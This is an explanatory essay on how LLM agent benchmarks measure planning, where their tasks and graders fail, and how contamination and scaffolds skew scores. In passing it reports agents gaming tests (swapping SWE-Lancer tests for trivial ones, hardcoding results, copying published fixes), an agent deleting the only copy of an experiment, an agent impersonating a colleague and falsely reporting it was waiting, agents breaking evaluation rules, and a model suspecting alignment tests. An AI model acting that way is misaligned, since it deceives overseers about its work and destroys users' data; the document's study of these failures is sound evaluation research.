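Most agent benchmarks check only the final state of the environment, which the agent may reach after dozens of actions. Finishing such a long task is much weaker evidence of planning for a language-model agent than for a person, who would rarely get that far without planning. Yehudai and colleagues list finer-grained evaluation among the field's main gaps.

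Suppose the airline's agent gets the traveller onto the evening flight. It may have worked out a route from the rules, remembered a published solution to the same task, reacted to each tool's reply with whatever seemed sensible next, or tried one call after another until something worked. All four runs end with the same database and get the same score. *RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) describes the equivalent in programming, where one agent diagnoses a bug and fixes it, while another tries five patches until the tests pass.

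Failure is just as ambiguous as evidence about planning, since a tool can break in the middle of a good plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating model, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

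The length of a run isn't evidence of planning. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn 20 steps into 80. In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for an address. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

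### Compounding error

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. The agent then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Raising *p* from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases its chance of completing 100 steps from about 37 to about 90 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

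*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

If any error fails the task and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. An agent that can suddenly finish tasks ten times as long may therefore be making a tenth as many errors per step, without being any better at planning.

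Real agents don't fit the assumptions, most obviously because they repair mistakes. If an agent errs on 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, only 0.1 per cent of its steps do lasting damage. Its success rate over 100 steps is then about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if it repaired none.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from mistakes, using 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task 30.5 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the agent with 99 per cent accuracy, it would finish about 56 per cent of its 100-step tasks (the 37 per cent without a mistake, plus 30.5 per cent of the rest).

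Recovery from mistakes depended on the task and the feedback from the environment. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because feedback exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but remained stuck. Two agents with the same planning skill could therefore have very different success rates if one works where errors are easier to see.

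Mistakes also tend to follow one another. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because hard tasks and weak models produce more errors throughout. To show causation, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they insert mistakes deliberately.

### Giving the model the plan

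Sinha and colleagues tested a model on a task with the planning removed. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it is given a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, so the task involves no decisions.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

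To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When all of those answers were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When some were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models also showed this "self-conditioning", but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

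The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six additions. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the result still shows that a model can complete more than 2,000 steps correctly in a task that requires no planning.

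Sinha and colleagues use their findings to reinterpret the Tower of Hanoi failures in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The models began with correct moves, so they apparently knew the method and failed to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows that poor execution is enough to make a long task fail, but not that it is the usual cause, because the experiment required no planning. The researchers also say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for real work, where several plans may be correct and an agent may undo its mistakes.

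Later studies of realistic tasks attribute more of the failures to planning. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from an earlier error. The errors that started a failure were more often errors in reasoning and planning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, reports that planning and memory errors come to dominate as tasks get longer. In both studies, a language model classified the errors. Rahman and colleagues also compared how two language-model judges decided whether a mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The judges' agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

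In 95 failed runs that Claude annotated for Wang and colleagues, the original mistake typically appeared early, 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. This looks more like a failure to revise a plan than an error in carrying it out, although Claude was the only annotator and nearly all the runs came from two kinds of system.

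### The Agent Planning Benchmark

The *Agent Planning Benchmark*, published in June 2026, grades plans before anyone carries them out. It has 4,209 cases in 22 domains, some with images or video, divided into five settings:

- **Whole plans (1,109 cases).** The model writes a complete plan and a sequence of tool calls in one go.
- **Next steps (900).** The model sees a partly finished run, including the tools' replies, and proposes the next one to three actions.
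- **Irrelevant tools (1,500).** The testers add between two and ten tools that look useful but aren't.
- **Broken tools (300).** An important tool returns an error, and a substitute is available.
- **Unsolvable tasks (400).** The instructions conflict, or the task lacks necessary information, a tool or an image.

A language model judges whether each plan is correct, grades its quality from 0 to 1, and sorts its errors into six categories: misunderstanding the goal, stopping early or leaving parts out, violating a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing facts. A plan that differs from the reference can still pass, but the judge, unlike a PDDL validator, can be wrong.

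The results for five of the twelve models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next steps correct | Switched to the substitute tool | Refused when a needed tool was missing | Refused when information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 75 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 65 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 16 | 19 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | 77.7 | 7 | 11 |
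| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 30 | 39 |

Every model did better at choosing the next steps than at writing a whole plan. Part of that gap is expected, because a whole plan gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The next-step cases also start from a history that the benchmark's designers validated, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier errors. A high next-step score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can complete a long task by choosing one step at a time.

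Irrelevant tools mainly reduce the rate of correct whole plans. In a matched comparison, GPT-5's rate fell from 77.3 to 55.4 per cent, while its next-step score fell from 85.3 to 78.7 per cent. One should not treat all of these settings as measures of the same ability, because Qwen3VL-235B was among the best at replacing a broken tool yet rarely wrote a correct whole plan. An agent needs only a simple rule, such as "if a tool fails, try the most similar one", to pass the broken-tool test.

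The benchmark's designers also tested whether better plans lead to better results. They used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated setting for tool use, and 200 from τ²-bench. Three models carried out each task without a plan, after writing a plan, and after revising that plan in response to a critique. Revising the plan raised the ToolSandbox score by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 and the average τ²-bench reward by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the original plan.

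These gains are consistent but much smaller than the improvement in the plans. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 43 to 83.5 per cent, but its reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The critiques came from Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model than any of the three. It was instructed not to leak hidden reference material, but its advice may still have helped in ways other than improving the planning.

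### Changing the conditions

A tester can learn more by running the same agent twice and changing one thing that should matter to a planner. The service desk offers an example of each kind of comparison:

| Change | Example | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a correct plan | The prompt lists the steps: check for a seat, cancel, book | A large gain suggests that planning was the weak point; continued failure suggests that execution was |
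| Withhold a plan | The tester deletes the airline's standard procedure from the prompt | If success barely changes, the agent plans for itself or already knows the routine |
| Change the environment midway | Someone else takes the last evening seat during the conversation | Whether the agent revises the rest of its plan |
| Remove a needed tool | The cancellation tool is missing | Whether the agent finds the upgrade route |
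| Make the goal impossible | The evening flight is full from the start | Whether the agent discovers this before it cancels the old ticket |
| Keep the length and vary the dependence | Ten separate refunds, then ten bookings that must fit together | Whether linked steps cause failures that the number of steps doesn't explain |

The full flight is an especially useful test because a reactive agent and a planning agent would behave differently before any error message appears. A planning agent checks for a seat before cancelling the existing booking, while a reactive agent cancels first and leaves the traveller with no ticket. A broken tool is a less useful test because an agent can respond to it sensibly without having looked ahead.

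In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these comparisons between supplying and withholding a plan. They analysed 21,120 runs by SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming agents, on real software bugs. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a four-part plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed the plan, omitted, added or reordered parts, or repeated the plan every five steps.

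Removing the whole plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which largely followed the same routine without being told to. They had probably learned it in training, so their success with or without the prompt is poor evidence that they worked out a plan for the task. Reminders generally helped. Leaving out one part of the plan did more harm overall than removing the whole plan, but DeepSeek-R1's figures partly reflect malformed tool calls, which it wrote in 349 cases when the instruction to reproduce the bug was left out.

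The model solved some bugs only without the plan. In those cases, the standard plan had led it to write a faulty test for reproducing the bug and then spend its time trying to pass that test. Without the plan, it wrote a correct patch directly. Liu and colleagues point out that the model may have recalled the patch from its training data.

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose planting different kinds of error in the tools' replies to test whether an agent revises its strategy midway through a run. The agent should correct a mistyped command but try a new approach when a tool can't do the job. An agent that repeats the same call in both cases is not revising its strategy. The researchers expect agents with equal success rates to differ on such tests, but they have not yet run the experiments.

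There is less evidence on dependence between steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) keeps the model fixed and varies how it chooses its actions while following chains of linked facts. As the chains got longer, accuracy fell quickly when the model picked the best-looking next step, and more slowly when it evaluated the consequences first. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The design is still useful because a difference between two strategies with the same model can't come from the model's general knowledge.

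### Whether the agent follows its written plan

Many agents write a plan before they act, but grading that plan may reveal little about what they do next. Liu and colleagues measure compliance in three parts: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the right order, and a penalty for phases outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product. For example, if an agent with a four-phase plan reproduces the bug before finding the relevant code but otherwise follows the plan, three of the four phases are in order, and its score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

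Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. On three of the four benchmarks, the models completed the planned steps in order in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. These figures are approximate because agreement between the checking program and human annotators was weak, as was agreement among the annotators themselves.

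Agents often did better when software enforced the plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks with the plan as text and 84 per cent when the software broke the task into subgoals and assigned them in turn. It solved 92 per cent when the software tried several plans and chose the best run, but that method benefits from extra attempts. With a plan that could not be revised, it solved only 56 per cent, so following a plan strictly does not explain the improvement.

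Departing from a plan can be the right decision. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that plans written before the agent interacts with the environment routinely violate constraints. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) scores how well an agent follows both its original plan and its revised ones. A low compliance score could mean that the agent lost track of its plan or that it changed course because of something it learned.

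A better test of whether a plan guides the agent is to change the plan and see whether the actions change. Liu and colleagues changed the plan so that the agent was told to reproduce the bug after patching it instead of before. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching as instructed, but Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first, so its order of steps came from habit rather than the plan in its prompt.

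Oota and colleagues also found that a judge's score for a plan's quality was almost unrelated to success on the same task, with correlations of at most 0.18. This seems to contradict the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where better plans improved results. Revising a bad plan can help even when small differences between good plans don't matter, so the two findings are compatible if most of the ALFWorld plans were already good and the agents ignored many of them. The average ALFWorld plan scored above 2.4 out of 3 in nearly every condition.

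### The objection that only results matter

For the tasks in the test, an airline may reasonably not care whether its agent planned, as long as travellers end up on the right flights. Attempts to score an agent's working methods also have weak support so far. Madiraju and Madiraju compared four scaffolds with the same model on 100 programming tasks. Their own scaffold, which enforces planning, had the best scores for both process and results. But writing a plan document counts towards the process score, and within each scaffold, a higher process score on a task did not significantly predict a better result.

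Some cases that seem to require inspecting an agent's process only require a better grader. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader marked the task as solved. The data loss was part of the outcome, so a grader that checked for it would have failed the run without any information about the agent's plan.

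The objection is weaker if the rules or tools may change, because a learned routine may then stop working. The airline can still decide from results alone if it tests the agent under the new conditions, including some in which the usual routine would do harm.

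## Are the tasks and graders sound?

An airline that judges its agent by results alone needs tasks that require the right ability and graders that recognise a good result. Published benchmarks often lack one or both. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the grading in seven and with the reporting in all ten. Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them, and audits in 2026 found both kinds in one of the most widely used programming benchmarks.

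### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for their audit. They started from 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards, and collected good practices and known errors. They added advice from fields such as software testing and lessons from their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist covers tasks, graders and reporting.

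The ten checks on tasks concern anything that could make a task easier or harder than its designers intended:

- **Tools.** Does the prompt state the software versions? Are outside services available, and does the harness stop the test if one goes down?
- **Environment.** Does the harness clear away everything left over from the previous run? Are the answers out of the agent's reach? Will the environment stay the same after release?
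- **Implementation.** Has somebody verified the reference answers and confirmed that each task is solvable, ideally with a program that solves it? Have the designers looked into odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones?

The checks on graders depend on how the grader works:

| Method | What the grader does | What the designers should make sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Looks for the right answer in the agent's reply | A reply that negates the answer fails, and so does a list of every possible answer |
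| Model-based grading | A language model judges the reply | The model agrees with people and with itself, and an agent cannot manipulate it |
| Program tests | Runs the code that the agent wrote | The tests cover the relevant code and unusual inputs, and give the same result each time |
| State matching | Compares the final environment with the expected one | Every valid outcome passes, and unwanted changes elsewhere count as failures |

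### The errors and their size

In 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves it unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 per cent for an agent based on GPT-4o. A few other tasks require only that the reply contain certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the shop tasks.

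SWE-Lancer tests whether an agent can fix bugs and add features to software. Its tests are in a password-protected archive on the computer where the agent works. The password prevents the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. An agent can therefore swap each test for one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1, and score 100 per cent without doing any work.

In KernelBench, agents write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The harness runs each kernel and a reference version on random inputs and compares the results. For some tasks, random inputs cannot expose a mistake. One task is to average the output of softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into *n* proportions adding up to 1. The average is always 1/*n*, so a kernel that ignores its input can pass. The harness also never varied the shape of the inputs or their layout in memory. Zhu and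 colleagues had a language model write extra tests, checked these by hand and ran them on kernels from an earlier study. The original tests had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. The benchmark's text matching accepted a response that contained the right answer among irrelevant material. Its model-based grader accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". For a question about a journey that takes 63 minutes, the grader also accepted an answer of a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, which total 53 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such errors raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

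An error in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, lowered scores. Some of its graders found the agent's result by looking for particular elements in the code of live web pages. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered the best open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28 per cent of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all 13 broken tasks.

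The 38 per cent on τ-bench and the 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer are what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw. They don't show that published scores were wrong by that much, because an agent that looks up a ticket and correctly refuses a refund deserves to pass. The KernelBench figure is more damaging to a published result, since it comes from kernels that a model wrote and that passed the benchmark's checks.

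### Repairs since the audit

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. One kind of attack inserts a SLEEP command into a database query. If the database pauses, the attacker learns that a guess about its contents was right. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command, which could appear there even if the database never ran it. This flaw raised success rates by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed suspiciously often, and they could reach the server directly, without going through the application. Closing that route lowered their success rate by 10 per cent.

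*WebArena Verified* is a repaired version of WebArena. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions, replaced the loose text matching, and added checks of the website's database for tasks that change something. The agent must now answer in a fixed format. According to *WebArena-Verified*, the guide to the benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, this format replaces the catch-all "N/A" with status codes such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply should no longer pass. On the one agent that the developers report, the repairs reduced wrongly failed runs by about 11 per cent, so the old graders had evidently been too strict as well as too lenient.

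XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, found similar cases when it revised that benchmark. One task was to join two data files, but the instructions didn't say what to do with the header rows, so several results were reasonable. Another task asked for a change to a program's background that the designers had marked as impossible, but agents made the change by installing an extension.

Language models now do much of the search for faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how agents help maintain Terminal-Bench 2.0. They gather evidence about each task, compare it with a list of possible defects and propose repairs for the maintainers to review. One requirement is that a solution known to be correct runs reliably within the benchmark's time and computing limits. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an audit that also checks the reference solution, which may be wrong.

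The largest such effort, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), covers 168 benchmarks and finds that the rate of serious defects varies widely between them. It lists major problems in 42 of 200 tasks from a benchmark on agents and privacy, 7 of 50 from one on financial work, and 5 of 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Because the audit was automated, it may have reported some defects that aren't real and missed others.

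### Correcting a score

Knowing how often a grader is wrong isn't enough to correct a score, because the direction of the errors matters too. BIRD tests whether an agent can turn a question into a database query. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 500 BIRD tasks in which 11.65 per cent of the reference queries were wrong. To correct the scores, they assume that the same share of passes and of failures is mistaken. If *p* is the measured score and *e* the error rate, the true success rate is then

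*s* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

The first term counts deserved passes, and the second counts undeserved failures. For the leading system, which scored 74.9 per cent, this gives about 69 per cent.

The assumption is doubtful. A wrong reference query will often make a right answer fail, but a wrong answer passes only if it happens to give the same wrong result. If the only effect of reference errors were to make right answers fail, equally often on easy and hard tasks, the true rate would be *p*/(1 − *e*), or about 85 per cent. The same error rate can therefore justify lowering the score by 6 points or raising it by 10, depending on which assumption is used.

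### SWE-bench Verified

The programming benchmark SWE-bench fails some correct solutions and passes some incorrect ones, and researchers have measured both kinds of error on a large scale. Each task gives the agent a bug report from an open-source project and the project's code. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees, taken from the developers' own fix. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had judged sound in a review of 1,699.

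The developers wrote their tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, so the tests may not catch a different, faulty fix. In one task, the program has to convert a database password to text before using it. The test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches (code changes) without the conversion passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 per cent). The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

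New tests can also be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that the tests they added for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution, and they revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation. If they missed any such tests, the 19.8 per cent includes some patches that work.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked whether the original tests reject reasonable fixes. In one task, a form crashes on a date with very large numbers. The test requires the form to return the text "0-0-0", which the bug report doesn't mention, so an agent that prevents the crash in another sensible way fails. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to compare every bug report with its tests, and flagged a task if both models labelled it as one where a reasonable fix could fail. They flagged 23 per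 cent of SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best agents solved, on average, 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others.

A low success rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61 per cent now passed, which would raise the agents' scores by 6.6 to 12 points. Some of these patches are probably wrong, because looser tests also accept incorrect patches. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed.

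One correction removes credit for faulty patches and the other gives credit for sound ones. Because the two are of similar size, an agent's overall score could be about right even though many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. The benchmark would still mislead anyone who uses it to learn which bugs agents can fix or to rank agents.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function called "get_annotation",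 which the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the bug report didn't describe. For example, one fix by the project's developers had dealt with three bugs, but the task described only one.

These faulty tasks number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Most further progress would therefore have had to come from tasks that were nearly impossible as described. Zhu and colleagues had given SWE-bench Verified full marks on all ten of their task checks, reasoning that every task came from a real bug with a known fix. Engineers found the faults only by reading the tasks one by one.

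Contamination makes such tasks solvable, because a model that remembers the official fix also knows the details that the bug report leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

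OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some official fixes or bug reports. Gemini reproduced both when given only a task's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

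OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. It later withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks to be broken. In another, engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had picked out, so they could not find faults in the rest. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which covered the whole set and judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

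The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks failed every correct solution, an agent that submitted only correct solutions could have scored at most 70 per cent. Higher scores are possible partly because the "broken" tasks include some with weak tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. Some agents may also have had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

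### Shortcuts

An agent that copies a fix takes a shortcut, passing the task without using the ability under test. The copied fix is correct, so a stricter grader would not catch the shortcut. Testers have to keep the answers out of the agent's reach or read the trajectories.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran many agents on nine benchmarks and used language models to search the logs for shortcuts and other problems. On AssistantBench, where agents must find information on the web, the researchers identified eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online, some of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Other agents scored better by guessing from common patterns than by searching as instructed. On two benchmarks of scientific programming, some agents wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass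 the tests.

The true number is at least eight and may be higher, because the search could have missed cases. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which reveals false alarms but not missed cases.

Kapoor and colleagues also found in the logs that the τ-bench developers had published an agent scaffold whose prompt included tasks from the benchmark among its worked examples. They noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they left that agent out of their results.

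Other findings from the logs suggest that scores understate ability. In roughly 40 per cent of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had found enough evidence.

Agents may also target the scoring system. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents in one cybersecurity evaluation had broken its rules, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

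### Language models as graders

A program can check whether two databases match, but not whether an agent explained the refund rules clearly. For such open-ended results, testers often use another language model as the grader. Model-based graders can be inconsistent, as was the one La Malfa and colleagues used for PlanBench. They can also be consistently wrong, which repeating the grading won't reveal. To find such errors, testers have to compare the grader's verdicts with human ones.

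The simplest comparison is the share of runs on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If a person and a model each fail 80 per cent of runs at random, they will agree 68 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected from chance:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. The two random graders would have a kappa of 0.

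*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share in the field as a whole may differ. Cohen's kappa, one such measure, suits two fixed graders who sort every item into categories. Caban recommends other statistics for larger panels, graded scales or missing ratings, and proposes a minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system.

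Aggarwal and Hu tested their two judges unusually well, using 112 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and 94 that both reviewers and agents had shown to be fine. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 94 per cent of the strict tasks but also 18 per cent of the good ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 89 per cent of the strict tasks and 4 per cent of the good ones. Requiring both to agree gave the same rates as Claude alone, so GPT-6.1 Sol added nothing on these tasks. Without the labelled tasks, nobody would have known which judge raised more false alarms.

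The judges agreed with each other on 91 per cent of these tasks, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.82. But most of the tasks were clear cases, on which three human reviewers had been unanimous. When the same judges assessed all of SWE-bench Verified, kappa fell to 0.61. Their error rates are therefore probably higher on ordinary tasks than on the test set.

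People and models may also notice different faults. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped with 74 per cent of the fault categories that the AI agents had assigned. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1 per cent. An audit by the models alone would have missed many of the tasks whose weak tests inflate agents' scores.

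Some errors affect particular groups of people. Caban notes that language-model judges are less accurate for some dialects than for others. The simulated customers in benchmarks like τ-bench have a similar weakness. Caban cites a study that compared them with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shop tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Agents also served speakers of African American English less well than speakers of standard American English, and the simulation predicted results for the first group less accurately. An airline that relied on such a test could miss poor service to some of its passengers.

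Designers can sometimes avoid model-based grading by changing the task. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains how the WebArena Verified developers reworded their tasks so that each has an answer in a specified format, which a program can compare exactly. This makes the results repeatable, but it works only for tasks with a definite answer. A person or a model would still have to judge, for example, whether an agent explained refund rules clearly.

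### When a model suspects a test

Even a sound task with a sound grader can give a misleading score if the model suspects a test and behaves differently than it would in real use. Developers train models partly on tasks that resemble tests, so a model can learn what earns a good mark in them. At the service desk, it might notice that the customer's story is implausible or that the airline has only 300 flights. It might then ask for consent more carefully than it would with a real traveller, or try to work out what the grader will reward instead of what the customer wants. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That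 figure doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result, and ordinary tests of ability may arouse less suspicion. To measure the effect on a score, testers would have to run the same tasks with and without the details that suggest a test.

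## How much of a score is due to the scaffold and the budget?

Even with sound tasks and graders, a benchmark score reflects the scaffold and the budget of tokens, time and attempts as well as the model. Changing the scaffold or the budget can move the same model's score by more than 30 percentage points.

### What a scaffold decides

Suppose two teams test the same model at the airline's service desk. One team's prompt contains only the airline's rules, while the other's adds worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two real scaffolds that differ in this way. One has a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the output format, and the other has about 2,000 words of examples and procedures.

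A scaffold's prompt can also contradict the benchmark's instructions. In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues found that their scaffold's prompt included an instruction to return an answer anyway and mark it "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores because the explanation counted as their answer.

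A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so memory matters in long conversations. A scaffold that drops the oldest messages first may lose the fact that the ticket is three days old, and the agent may then offer a refund that the rules forbid. Summarising old messages instead could keep that fact.

The scaffold also turns the model's text into tool calls. If the model writes a stray comma in a call to book a flight, a strict parser reports a failed call, while a lenient one repairs it and the booking goes through. Stopping rules and retries can also change whether the agent succeeds. One team might end every run after 30 messages and accept only the first answer, while another lets the agent continue and correct itself.

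### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

To measure these effects, testers have to run the same models with different scaffolds on the same tasks. Such comparisons were rare before Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025. Earlier work had tested four or more of the leaderboard's models with a single scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks.

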